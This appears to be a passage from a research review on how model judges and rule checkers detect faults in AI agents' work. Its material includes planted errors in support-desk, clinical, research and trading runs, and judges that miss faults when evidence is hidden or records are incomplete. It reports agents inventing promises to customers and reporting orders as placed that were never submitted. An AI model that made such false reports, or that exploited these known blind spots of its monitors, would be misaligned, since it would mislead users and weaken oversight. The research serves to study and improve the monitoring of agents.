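| View | Instruction | False alarms | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, early stop | Δ, invented promise |
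|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | judge the reply | 23% | 0 | +0.78 | +0.14 |
| Reply only | check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.80 | +0.18 |
| All steps | judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.94 | +0.26 |
| All steps | check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.88 | +0.18 |

Telling a judge to check steps it cannot see did not help it catch faults that leave the reply unchanged. In the third row, which is more surprising, the judge saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply itself gave a reason to. It still flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had made without the check or for the wrong amount, and none of the parent records. It flagged 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 wrong tool calls. The narrower instruction therefore made no difference for faults that involved money, but a large difference for procedural slips that did not affect the result.

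The clinical study divides the view more finely. These figures are averages over the six judges when they had to examine each step:

| View | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus responses from the record | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

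Showing judges the health record's responses as well as the tool calls raised Δ by 0.39 over all faults, and false alarms fell from 39% to 7%. Without the responses, a judge that sees an order for potassium cannot determine whether it was right, because the laboratory result behind it is missing. Judges that saw only the tool calls often flagged such orders.

When the judges saw only the tool calls, they missed none of the 12 faults in the most harmful category, but when they saw the full trajectory, they missed 6%. They caught every dangerous fault with less information partly because they flagged so much, so the rate of missed dangerous faults is misleading on its own.

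Replacing the step-by-step instruction with a clinical safety checklist had little effect. The checklist covered patient identity, evidence, medication details, required checks and completion. It raised Δ from 0.81 to 0.83 for faults that left the answer unchanged and from 0.59 to 0.65 for the others. With the view held constant, no change of instruction changed Δ by more than 0.10. The instruction mattered more in Mohammadi's experiment, probably because one of the instructions told the judge to ignore most of what it saw. Ghafouri's most general instruction already asked whether the agent had completed the task correctly and safely, so a checklist had less to add.

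### Contradictions that were in the judge's view

Detection varied widely between clinical faults when the judge had the full trajectory and the step-by-step instruction. The table gives the percentage of faulty copies that each method flagged.

| Planted fault | Copies | Benchmark grader | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
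| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 99 | 100 |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 85 |
| Required laboratory check deleted | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Order reported as placed but never submitted | 60 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 100 | 70 | 49 | 35 |

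The order that contradicts the laboratory result is the closest of these to the reversed trade. The agent either orders a treatment when the result is above the threshold for it or orders nothing when the result is below. The judges could see both the result and the decision, but a majority of them still missed 9 of the 60 cases. The coded checker, which compares the two directly, caught them all. A wrong unit or a mismatched patient number may be easier to catch because the judge only has to look at the right line. To catch a contradictory order, the judge has to find the result, apply the threshold and work out what the agent should have done.

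The average judge's 95% recall on deleted laboratory checks partly reflects a tendency to flag this kind of case even when the agent had done the check. Ghafouri reports a Δ between 0.45 and 0.74 for the types that involve missing steps or misused evidence. If recall is 95% and Δ is at most 0.74, the judges must have flagged at least 21% of the matching clean parents, compared with 6% of clean parents overall.

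The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs from which a check had been deleted. It compares the agent's answers with reference answers and applies rules to the orders the agent submits. Deleting a request for a laboratory result changes neither the answers nor the orders, so the grader had the same problem as an outcome-only judge, even though it is ordinary code and doesn't make mistakes through inattention.

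The most difficult fault, and the only one that required judges to compare a statement with its source, was a reported value that contradicts the record, such as a final answer that gives a different laboratory result from the one the server returned. Showing the judges the server's responses raised Δ by 0.64. Then adding the agent's reasoning lowered it by 0.18, to 0.45. Ghafouri did not test why. The planted error sometimes appears in the reasoning too, so a judge may read a fluent account built around the wrong number and not check it against the server's response.

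Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a trajectory safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record, so it had detected the defect but failed to act on it.

The support desk's invented promises produced a similar failure. Mohammadi added one of four sentences to the final reply, telling the customer that a replacement was on its way, that the agent had cancelled a subscription, that the customer's account had received a €10 voucher, or that a courier would collect the item. Nothing in the runs supported these claims, and the judge's prompt included the rule that replies may include only claims that the tool responses support. The step judge caught the false claim in all eight cases with the voucher, but in only one of the 42 cases with the other three sentences. In one run with the cancelled subscription, it found all six steps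 correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

According to a keyword count, the judge mentioned the reply in 39 of its 41 misses on these faults, and in at least 11 it named the invented sentence and accepted it. The overall Δ of +0.18 therefore depends mainly on how often the voucher happened to appear, and a different set of invented sentences could have produced a much higher or lower figure. The result does show that having the evidence and an explicit rule was not enough to make this model check the reply.

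### More judges, specialist judges and coded rules

Combining judges helped little in these studies because the judges mostly made the same mistakes. A majority vote over three samples of Mohammadi's step judge took about three times as long as a single pass and brought no measurable gain. For 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, none of the three samples had flagged the run. In the clinical study, combining six different models raised Δ from 0.81 for the best individual judges to about 0.85.

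Medical training did not help either. MedGemma 27B, a medically trained version of Gemma 3 27B, had a Δ of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the general model. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any.

Coded rules complemented the judges better because they missed different faults. Ghafouri's checker caught 71% of the planted faults and a majority of the judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, without using the benchmark's reference answers. They caught every fault of the seven types other than misreported values, so the remaining 3%, about a dozen faults, must all have been of that type.

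By the same calculation, Mohammadi's eight rules and the step judge together would have missed 41 of the 300 faults at the support desk, all of them invented promises. The rules caught every fault of four types but did not check the text of the reply, and the step judge caught all the wrong tool calls that the rules missed. In both studies, combining code with model judges would have caught every fault in the agent's actions and missed only false statements in its reports.

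The 97% result does not come with a fair estimate of false alarms. Ghafouri selected the clean parents partly because they passed the checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them.

### Do planted faults stand in for natural ones?

Software engineers have debated for decades whether planted faults can stand in for real ones, and their evidence supports a cautious yes for software. Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five programs. The coupling effect held for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation, and 17% had no connection with mutants. Papadakis,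 Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, were more sceptical. They found that mutants were a good guide for improving a test suite, but that mutation scores correlated only weakly with real fault detection.

There is much less evidence on judges of agents. Mohammadi ran the support agent on the 14B model for 60 cases and labelled the runs using the coded rules and a check of the result. Thirteen runs were faulty, all of them early stops. The step judge caught 6 of these 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In all seven misses, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that read like a resolution. The planted early stops always ended with a holding message, which is much easier to recognise as unfinished.

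The outcome-only judge caught 11 of the 13 but also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, while the step judge flagged only 4 of those 47. Recall minus the false-alarm rate is 0.46 for the outcome-only judge and 0.38 for the step judge, which reverses their order on planted faults. Thirteen faulty runs of one type are too few to say which judge is better on natural errors. The labels also miss wrong tool calls and invented promises, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. In addition, the same model was both agent and judge. Still, the step judge's perfect score on four types of planted fault clearly does not predict how well it detects errors that an agent makes by itself.

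The clinical study offers better evidence that its fault types occur naturally. A quarter of the 1,260 agent runs broke at least one of the checker's rules, most often through a missing laboratory check, an incorrect order, or an action that the agent reported but never submitted. Ghafouri planted all three types of fault. The grader also missed faults in real runs, though rarely. The checker flagged nine of the 587 runs that the grader accepted. In those nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the result that justified the decision. Ghafouri used only the grader and the checker on these natural errors, so there is no corresponding figure for the judges.

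The choice of clean parent runs also affects the results. All 100 clean runs at the support desk follow the same script, with one branch for refunds and one for escalations, so a false-alarm rate of zero shows only that the judge accepted runs that follow this script, and real agents are less tidy. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that required the script's exact order of steps, and it caught all 50 wrong tool calls without a false alarm on the scripted runs. On the model-driven runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that had passed the other checks, many because the agent had escalated more than once. In the clinical study, most parents are real runs, but 32 of the 34 with medication orders are scripted, so the figures for dose errors come almost entirely from scripted parents.

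Scripted copies can also contain clues that a natural fault would not. In 75 of the support-desk faults, the agent refunded the full price but the reply still gave the lower, authorised amount, because the program kept the original reply. The model-driven agent stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. A judge that sees the steps could catch the planted version by noticing the mismatch. The mismatch probably explains little of the detection, because the judge with the narrow instruction also caught all 25 skipped checks in which the amounts agreed.

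It is also hard to ensure that a planted change is a fault, and a representative one. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine changes to trajectories, including a corrupted argument, a swapped tool name, an altered tool result, a deleted intermediate step, and padding with repeated steps. The judge sees the original and altered runs side by side and picks the better one, and the original always counts as the right choice. That is reasonable for an altered tool result, but a run with a deleted intermediate step may still do everything the task required. The side-by-side format is also easier than the usual task, where the judge has no correct run for comparison. The paper reports results only for ordinary text, not for trajectories. In those tests, a 7B judge preferred the undamaged English answer in 81.5% of its decisions but gave the same verdict in both orders of presentation for only 63%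 of the items.

The mix of planted faults can make a judge look better than it is. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which applies mutation testing to judges of software design diagrams, warns that easy mutants can dominate the total and hide weakness on subtle ones. In the clinical experiment, nearly half of the 416 copies contain a wrong patient, dose, unit or code, which the judges rarely missed. Without those four types, the average judge's recall falls from 84% to about 74%. At a hospital whose agents mostly misreported values, recall would be closer to 49%.

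All the judges in both studies are open-weight models, and Mohammadi's are small by current standards. In both model families that Ghafouri tested at two sizes, the larger judge did better, so a frontier model might well catch more contradictory orders and false reports than these judges did.

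## Experiments that corrupt reasoning or remove evidence in research and document work

In the support desk and hospital record tasks, a written rule or a stored value determined whether a step was right. Open-ended research has no such standard. The agent searches, reads and writes a long report with citations, and two sound reports on the same question can draw on different sources and emphasize different points. Experimenters can still make a good run worse in one place, or withhold from the judge the document that would expose an error.

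The first tests of this kind used single responses. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi et al., 2024) found that leading models of the time, including GPT-4, detected only a small share of the errors in language models' answers. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni et al., 2024) planted faults in answers and found that judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average.

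### One altered step in a research run

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built 472 pairs from the work of research agents, each pairing an original with a copy that has one fault written into it. The fault affects the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, its use of tools in 132, and the final report in 200. The faults cover 17 types of failure, such as repeating a search that adds nothing, ignoring evidence the agent has found, inventing a study, or attaching a claim to the wrong source. The researchers took these types from earlier work on research agents and compared them with errors that agents had made on their own.

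To make a flawed copy, the researchers chose one step and confirmed that the intended failure was not already there. They then gave a language model a definition of the failure, and the model rewrote the step, keeping it fluent and plausible and leaving everything before and after it unchanged. For reports, the model rewrote a single passage.

In one run, the agent researches whether a stimulating environment affects brain inflammation in young and old mice. In the original step, it lists a review of studies in which long periods in such an environment lowered inflammatory markers, and an experiment with a similar result in mice that had lived in one since middle age. In the altered step, the agent omits both findings, claims that the search mostly returned work on ordinary ageing, and goes straight to what is still missing. The search results remain in the record, so a judge could find the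 omission by comparing the step with them.

Software discarded pairs with no real change or with damaged formatting. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing then checked that the edited copy contained the intended failure, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. They agreed closely (kappa 0.86), but their screen showed them the intended failure and highlighted the changed words. The kappa therefore supports the labels but doesn't measure how many of these faults a person would find when reading one whole run unaided.

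The originals may contain other errors. Both versions share them, so they cannot by themselves explain a difference in score.

Some pairs do not contain a substantive defect, so a judge that gives both versions the same score is not always wrong. Thirty of the report pairs change only the quality of the writing. In one, "admits" becomes "admit", which does not affect the mathematics. An omission in a single planning note may also do little harm when the later steps and the final report are unchanged from the original run.

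### What a strictly higher score measures

Fourteen models served as judges, six with open weights and eight proprietary. In the main test, each judge read one whole trajectory or report at a time and scored it on several criteria, such as coherence and agreement with the evidence. The overall score was the mean of these. A judge succeeded on a pair only if it gave the original a strictly higher overall score than the copy.

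Equal totals therefore count as failures, and 50% is not the score that guessing would produce. Suppose a judge's scores have nothing to do with the planted fault, so that the two totals are independent draws from the same distribution. If the probability of a tie is t, the judge succeeds with probability

(1 − t) / 2

A judge that spreads its scores evenly over ten values ties on 10% of pairs and succeeds on 45%. If it gives 80% of runs a 4 and the rest a 5, it ties on 68% and succeeds on 16%. If it gives everything a 4, it succeeds on none.

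These are the results for eight of the judges, as percentages of pairs:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 9.5 |

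The best judge in each column failed on roughly half the pairs or more. No threshold or gate can explain these failures, because even a quarter-point drop in the total would have counted as a success. In most of the failures, then, either the fault did not affect the scores or something else outweighed its effect.

The figures are harder to interpret as a measure of detection because accuracy does not distinguish ties from pairs in which the copy scored higher. An accuracy of 46% could come from a judge that tied on all the other pairs, which would show real but limited sensitivity, or from one that scored the copy higher on another 46%, which would show none. The share of pairs in which the original wins minus the share in which the copy wins would be closer to a measure of paired discrimination, but calculating it requires a separate count of ties. Qwen3-32B's 0.0% on reasoning almost certainly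 reflects ties, since a judge whose scores varied at random would have put the original ahead at least occasionally in 140 pairs.

No judge was best at everything. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 53.0% of the tool-use pairs but only 19.3% of the reasoning pairs, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, did best on reasoning but was mediocre on tool use. Results also varied with the type of fault. GPT-5.4 scored the original higher in 10 of the 11 pairs where the agent had chosen the wrong tool. The best judge succeeded on 38.0% of the pairs where a reasoning step invented or ignored evidence, two faults that Wang and colleagues group together in their main results.

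### Scoring one step at a time

The researchers then had the judge assess less at a time. For trajectories, it received the question and the steps completed so far, and scored one candidate step instead of the whole trajectory. For reports, it scored one passage. The judge's accuracy rose in every comparison. The trajectory columns below use the reasoning pairs, and "criteria" means that the judge scored several named criteria instead of giving one overall mark.

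| Judge | Criteria? | Whole trajectory | One step | Whole report | One passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 22.9 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 25.0 | 55.7 | 12.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 0.0 | 34.3 | 14.5 | 37.6 |

Some of this gain would be hard to reproduce in practice. The narrower view shows the judge the altered step, but a team checking a new run does not know which step to show. It would have to score every step and then decide what to do with dozens of results, each of which could be a false alarm. Even with the narrower view, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on more than 40% of pairs.

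Whole-run judging was better for two types of failure: shallow reflection, where the agent summarises its results without noticing what they lack, and drift away from the topic. Both can look harmless in isolation, and a reader can recognise them only by knowing the purpose of the rest of the run or report.

Named criteria helped every judge on reports, by as much as 33.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro on single passages. On trajectories they sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and Qwen3-32B did 12.9 points worse with them on single steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker judges cannot apply several criteria reliably to a long record. Part of the gain may simply come from fewer ties between two versions, because the mean of four marks from 1 to 5 has 17 possible values, while one overall mark from 1 to 10 has ten. Asking judges to write out their reasoning before marking increased the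 benefit of the criteria mainly for stronger judges on reports.

In another format, the judge chose between the two versions twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Among the proprietary models, the most accurate settings combined this comparison with written reasoning and were also among the most expensive. Direct comparison avoids many accidental ties but requires a second version of the work. Accuracy fell, most sharply for trajectories, when the judge had to pick the original out of a group containing four to seven faulty copies. This is expected, since the judge fails if it ties the original with any one of the copies.

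### Judges with and without the source

A judge can't detect some of the planted errors from the report alone. One edit changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound, in a sentence about fertilising crops. The edited sentence is grammatical and self-consistent, so a judge has to know the chemistry or read the source to catch the error.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much seeing the source helps a judge. They gave each judge the same work twice, once without the source material the work was supposed to respect and once with it, keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same. Most of the errors were ones that language models had made unprompted and human annotators had already marked, so the study usefully complements experiments that plant faults. However, it tested finished texts rather than an agent's full trajectory.

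In one example from their data, a system was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It had retrieved three passages, and it answered that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost. The judge found nothing wrong with this answer in three separate runs without the passages. When given the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The answer was cautious and well written, and its only defect was saying that evidence was missing when the system had retrieved it.

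The main comparison used three judges of increasing capability: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The most expensive costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three.

| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for locating marked errors in 300 answers | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |
| Share of the text flagged in error-free answers | 73% to 80% | 25% to 57% |
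| Balanced accuracy on 1,100 claims | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |

On both datasets, the worst judge with the source scored higher than the best judge without it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored an F1 of 0.217 when it saw only the answers, while a mid-tier judge that could also read the passages scored 0.336. The datasets come with their own scoring rules or labels, so neither result depends on a language model to decide what counts as a catch.

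Judges predictably do better at deciding whether a document supports a claim when they can see the document. The more informative finding is that capability made little difference without it, as balanced accuracy varied by only 0.022 across the three judges. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a plateau over a narrow range of models, not as proof that greater knowledge can never help. They also report that most of the quantitative predictions they derived from theory failed, so their measurements are a better guide than their theory.

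Giving the judge the source did not always raise recall. On a set of news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. Recall minus the false-alarm rate rose from 0.13 to 0.54.

How much recall rises when a judge is given the source also depends on how an experimenter matches the judge's complaints to the marked errors. In a sample of 562 errors, when a small language model decided whether each complaint identified an error, the source raised recall from 65% to 91%. When an error instead counted as found if the text the judge quoted overlapped with it, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it. A judge can score well under the second procedure by flagging nearly everything, because quoting most of an answer will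 overlap with nearly every error in it. Checks with a second model supported the first procedure on this dataset, but no person audited the small model's decisions.

A judge without the source could not make up for it by reading the answer more carefully. When the researchers added a tool that looked for contradictions within the answer, this judge raised far fewer false alarms, but its recall fell from 65% to 30%. Most of the marked errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer.

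Across 49 categories of error in four datasets, giving the judge the source helped most when the evidence of the error lay outside the text being judged. On average, recall rose by 21 points when that evidence was wholly outside the text and fell by 10 points when it was wholly inside. On long-document summaries, access to the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge could not use a source of that length.

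### A record with missing entries

A judge may also receive incomplete evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied judges that check whether the document an answer cites is still in force. An answer can quote a contract, regulation or technical standard accurately and still be wrong because a later document has replaced it.

Their data come from the technical standards of the internet, known as RFCs, whose publisher keeps an exact index of which RFC replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that cited the outdated document. They also wrote three correct answers:

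- one that cited the new document
- one that cited the old document for a date before its replacement
- one that cited a different old document, which a later one had updated but left in force

The last two show whether a judge objects to every old document. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations but also rejected 43 of the 48 answers that were correct for the date in the question.

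The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any sentence that stated the replacement removed. In some conditions they also saw a line from an amendment record giving the status of the cited document. When that line was correct, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 faults, about what a simple lookup would achieve. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as current. These are the catches on those 24:

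| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, although it had both texts each time. This also happened when the researchers deleted a second random half, which shared 12 documents with the first. The judges still missed most of the faults even when the record used the phrase "no replacement recorded", which is true of an incomplete record. In most of the misses with the "in force" line, the judge made no comment.

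Shah and colleagues then gave the judges an option to report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never. Gemini could probably detect many of the conflicts it had passed without comment, so its failure was often in scoring rather than detection. There is little sign that the other three detected the conflicts. The researchers added this condition after seeing the main results and tried only one wording.

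The warning restored most of the catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back their false alarms. When the record was labeled unverified, GPT-5.5 rejected 10 of the 48 correct answers about updated documents, compared with none when the record was presented as authoritative and 8 when the judge had only the texts. The three judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts. If they had weighed one against the other, they would have had no new reason to reject answers whose citations were supported by both.

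These results come from 36 distinct replacements, and Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They still suggest that a developer who tests a judge with a complete record will see near-perfect results but learn almost nothing about what the judge will do when an entry is missing.

### Right-reason scoring

A catch in that table counts only if the judge named the cited document and objected that another had replaced it. An objection to the wording would not count. This rule, which can be called right-reason scoring, is useful in fault injection because a judge may flag a faulty copy for something unrelated to the planted fault.

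The rule made a large difference in an earlier study that Shah and colleagues include as an appendix to their paper. The study used synthetic applications for rooftop solar panels in India, with faulty answers that relied on regulatory clauses that had since been replaced. When shown both the old and new clauses, Qwen 2.5 14B objected to 62% of the faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 33%. Gemma 4 26B objected to 76% and gave the right reason for 24%. A larger Qwen model objected to 35 of 42 faulty answers and gave the right reason for 4.

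There is good reason not to rely on these numbers. A person applied the scoring rule by hand to 50 replies and agreed with the automatic scorer on 35 of them (70%), but the researchers had planned to require 95%. Ten of the 15 disagreements were about whether a judge had named the wrong clause or given the wrong reason. Both count as misses, so those ten do not affect the number of catches, but the disagreements still show that the rule is hard for people to apply consistently.

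The answer key had worse problems. Reviewers disagreed with it on 18 of 60 candidate cases, which the researchers dropped, and judged only 23 of 40 supposedly correct answers to be correct. Some of the judges' objections that seemed irrelevant may therefore have been valid. Shah and colleagues present the solar study as descriptive only and base none of their main findings on it.

In the RFC study, where the key is reliable, the rule hardly changed the number of catches. When the judges saw both texts, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 faults and Gemini caught 43 under either way of counting, while Claude's count fell from 38 to 37. The task is narrow and the judges had the relevant evidence, so they had little else to object to. In the pilot, when Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11.

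The rule mattered much more for the correct answers. Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new document, but never because it considered the document out of date. Gemini's flag rate was 44 points higher on faulty answers than on these correct ones when any objection counted, and 90 points higher when only objections about whether the document was current counted. Right-reason scoring can therefore raise an estimate of a judge's ability as well as lower it.

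Comparing each faulty copy with its clean original also cancels out irrelevant objections that the judge raises equally often to both, but it does not show whether the judge understood the fault.

### Why a missing item is harder to detect than a wrong one

A judge can look for wrong statements by checking each claim in a report against the source. To find omissions, the judge has to go through the source, decide which items the report needed, and check whether each one is there. A report with ten claims may be based on hundreds of sentences of source material, most of which does not belong in the report.

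Kumar and colleagues found that a judge could keep 98% of its recall when it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. This is an efficient way to find claims that the source contradicts. But a search based on the answer's claims is unlikely to retrieve evidence on a point the answer never raises. In the earlier trading example, sentences selected for their similarity to "slightly weak sales" would probably not include the notice about the cancelled contract.

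The study also has direct but weak evidence on completeness. A language model sorted the questions behind 166 answers by whether a full reply had to include every relevant item or only one. Without the source, the judge found 53% of the marked errors when the reply had to include every item and 71% when one was enough. Giving the judge the source raised those rates by 39 and 25 percentage points, respectively. The difference between the two gains was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

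It is also harder to tell whether an omission is an error than whether a number is false, because leaving out a fact may be a mistake in one report and good editing in another. Omissions can be easy to catch when a rule states what the work must contain. In Ghafouri's hospital study, for example, the judges flagged most of the deleted laboratory checks. But a research question rarely comes with a list of the evidence that a good answer must cite.

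Giving the judge a model answer instead of that list can make it treat harmless differences as faults. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct, human-written summary alongside the news article, the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. Their explanation is that good summaries of the same article select different facts, so the judge reported true sentences as unsupported because the human-written summary did not contain them. On questions with a single correct answer, giving the judge that answer improved its accuracy.

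A record that lists no replacement for a document is also ambiguous, because either nobody replaced the document or the entry is missing. Shah and colleagues' judges mostly acted as if nobody had replaced it, although the prompt already contained the texts they could have used to correct this mistake.

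## Experiments with trading and investment agents

Investment returns provide an outside test of an agent's trades, but they arrive late and depend heavily on chance. Evaluators therefore also ask model judges to grade the rationale, the agent's written explanation of its trades. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an investment thesis that looks wrong for two quarters and turns out right over five years. A short-term trade can also make money by luck.

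### How often a bad strategy makes money

Investors often measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of cash divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. If monthly returns are independent and normally distributed, a bad strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of −0.5 will still beat cash in 44% of months and 31% of years. A good strategy with a ratio of +0.5 needs about 16 years before its average excess return is two standard errors above zero, which is longer than a developer choosing between two versions of an agent can wait.

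Agents with similar returns can also differ widely in how well they follow rules. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2026) ran five models as trading agents for 30 days in April and May 2026, using live prices and simulated money. In one version of the experiment, the agents had to follow written trading rules. GPT-5.4 returned 5.74% and DeepSeek-V3.2 returned 5.77%, but a program that checked every round of decisions found that GPT-5.4 had kept all the hard rules in only 68% of its rounds, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

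The agents add more noise, because a model rarely makes the same series of decisions twice. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, Xue (2026) ran 450 pairs of market simulations. Both runs in a pair began with the same prompt, but one filled orders immediately and the other added delays and higher costs. The full series of decisions matched in only 89 pairs, all from one model that hardly ever traded. In 61% of the pairs that diverged, the first responses already differed, before order execution could have had any effect.

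Grading the process gives steadier rankings than grading returns. Zhao and colleagues scored their agents' tool use, with a model judge supplying just over half of the score and programs the rest. In the cumulative rankings, pairs of agents swapped places from one day to the next 21 times when ranked by return and never when ranked by tool use. But a judge that always preferred longer explanations would also produce a stable ranking. Grok-4.20 had the lowest tool-use score and the highest return of the four agents in this comparison, and thirty days of trading can't show which figure was misleading.

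### What a direct test would require

The most direct test would be to take a sound investment run, make the trade contradict the analysis or delete the evidence for it, and measure how far the judge's score falls. None of the experiments described here does this. The earlier example of the reversed order is only an illustration.

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes TradeArena, a simulator that keeps the records needed for a direct test. It stores what the agent wanted to hold, what a separate risk check allowed, and which orders the simulated market filled. These records also show that a mismatch between the analysis and the final trade is not always a fault. In a test with 51 stocks, GPT-5.5 at one point wanted to hold 160% of the portfolio's value in two classes of Alphabet shares whose prices moved almost identically. The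 risk check cut this to 9.5%. A judge that compared the agent's rationale with the final holding would find a large discrepancy, although the risk check had worked as intended. An evaluator who plants a contradiction in such a record therefore has to make sure that no legitimate step explains it.

TradeArena includes a mechanical check for unsupported claims in rationales. It flags four things:

- outside information that was not in the agent's prompt
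- a view of the market's direction that contradicts the latest price move
- high confidence based on weak price evidence
- a claim that there have been no risk problems when the record shows some

This program compares the rationale with the market data and the agent's history, so it would not detect an order that contradicts the rationale. It would also flag a trader who had good reasons to buy after a fall. Xue presents the flags as a rough proxy and offers no human labels to validate them.

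Zhao and colleagues address the question more directly by scoring evidence faithfulness, which measures whether the agent's reasoning rests on what its tools returned. Two judge models scored the same 680 runs and ranked the four agents in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 1, their faithfulness scores were within 0.1 of each other in 81% of cases, compared with 96% for scores of whether the agent had gathered enough information. Faithfulness seems harder for the judges to assess, but their agreement doesn't show how many unfaithful rationales both accepted.

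### Confident errors and short correct answers

ValueBlindBench tests LLM judges on rationales whose quality is supposed to be known in advance. Chang and colleagues gave four models a simple cryptocurrency trading task. In each round, a model received 60 one-minute price bars, its current holdings and a set of limits, then made a few trades and wrote a rationale. The models completed 1,000 ordinary rounds across five kinds of market.

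Three judges from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every rationale from 1 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria. As controls, the researchers added 50 long, confident rationales that were wrong and 50 correct rationales of at most 60 tokens (here, roughly words). The short ones cited at least three features of the data and did not hedge. Claude scored each rationale three times and the other judges once each, for 5,500 calls on 1,100 trajectories.

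| Rationales | Number | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounds | 1,000 | 4.35 |
| Confident but wrong | 50 | 1.44 |
| Short but correct | 50 | 1.54 |

Taken alone, the score for the wrong rationales reflects well on the judges. Chang and colleagues had predicted that these controls would fall in the bottom quarter of the ordinary scores, and they did by a wide margin, even though they were long and confidently written.

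The short, correct rationales scored 2.81 points below the ordinary ones and only 0.10 above the wrong ones. A cutoff of 3 would reject both sets of controls, so a team using it could not tell from a rejection whether the rationale was wrong.

The low score for the short controls also makes the result for the wrong rationales less convincing. The study reports no correct originals to compare with the wrong rationales. The ordinary rationales are a poor substitute because they came from working agents and nobody had established that they were correct. The paper does not explain how the wrong rationales were written, and it leaves tests that reverse a single fact for future work.

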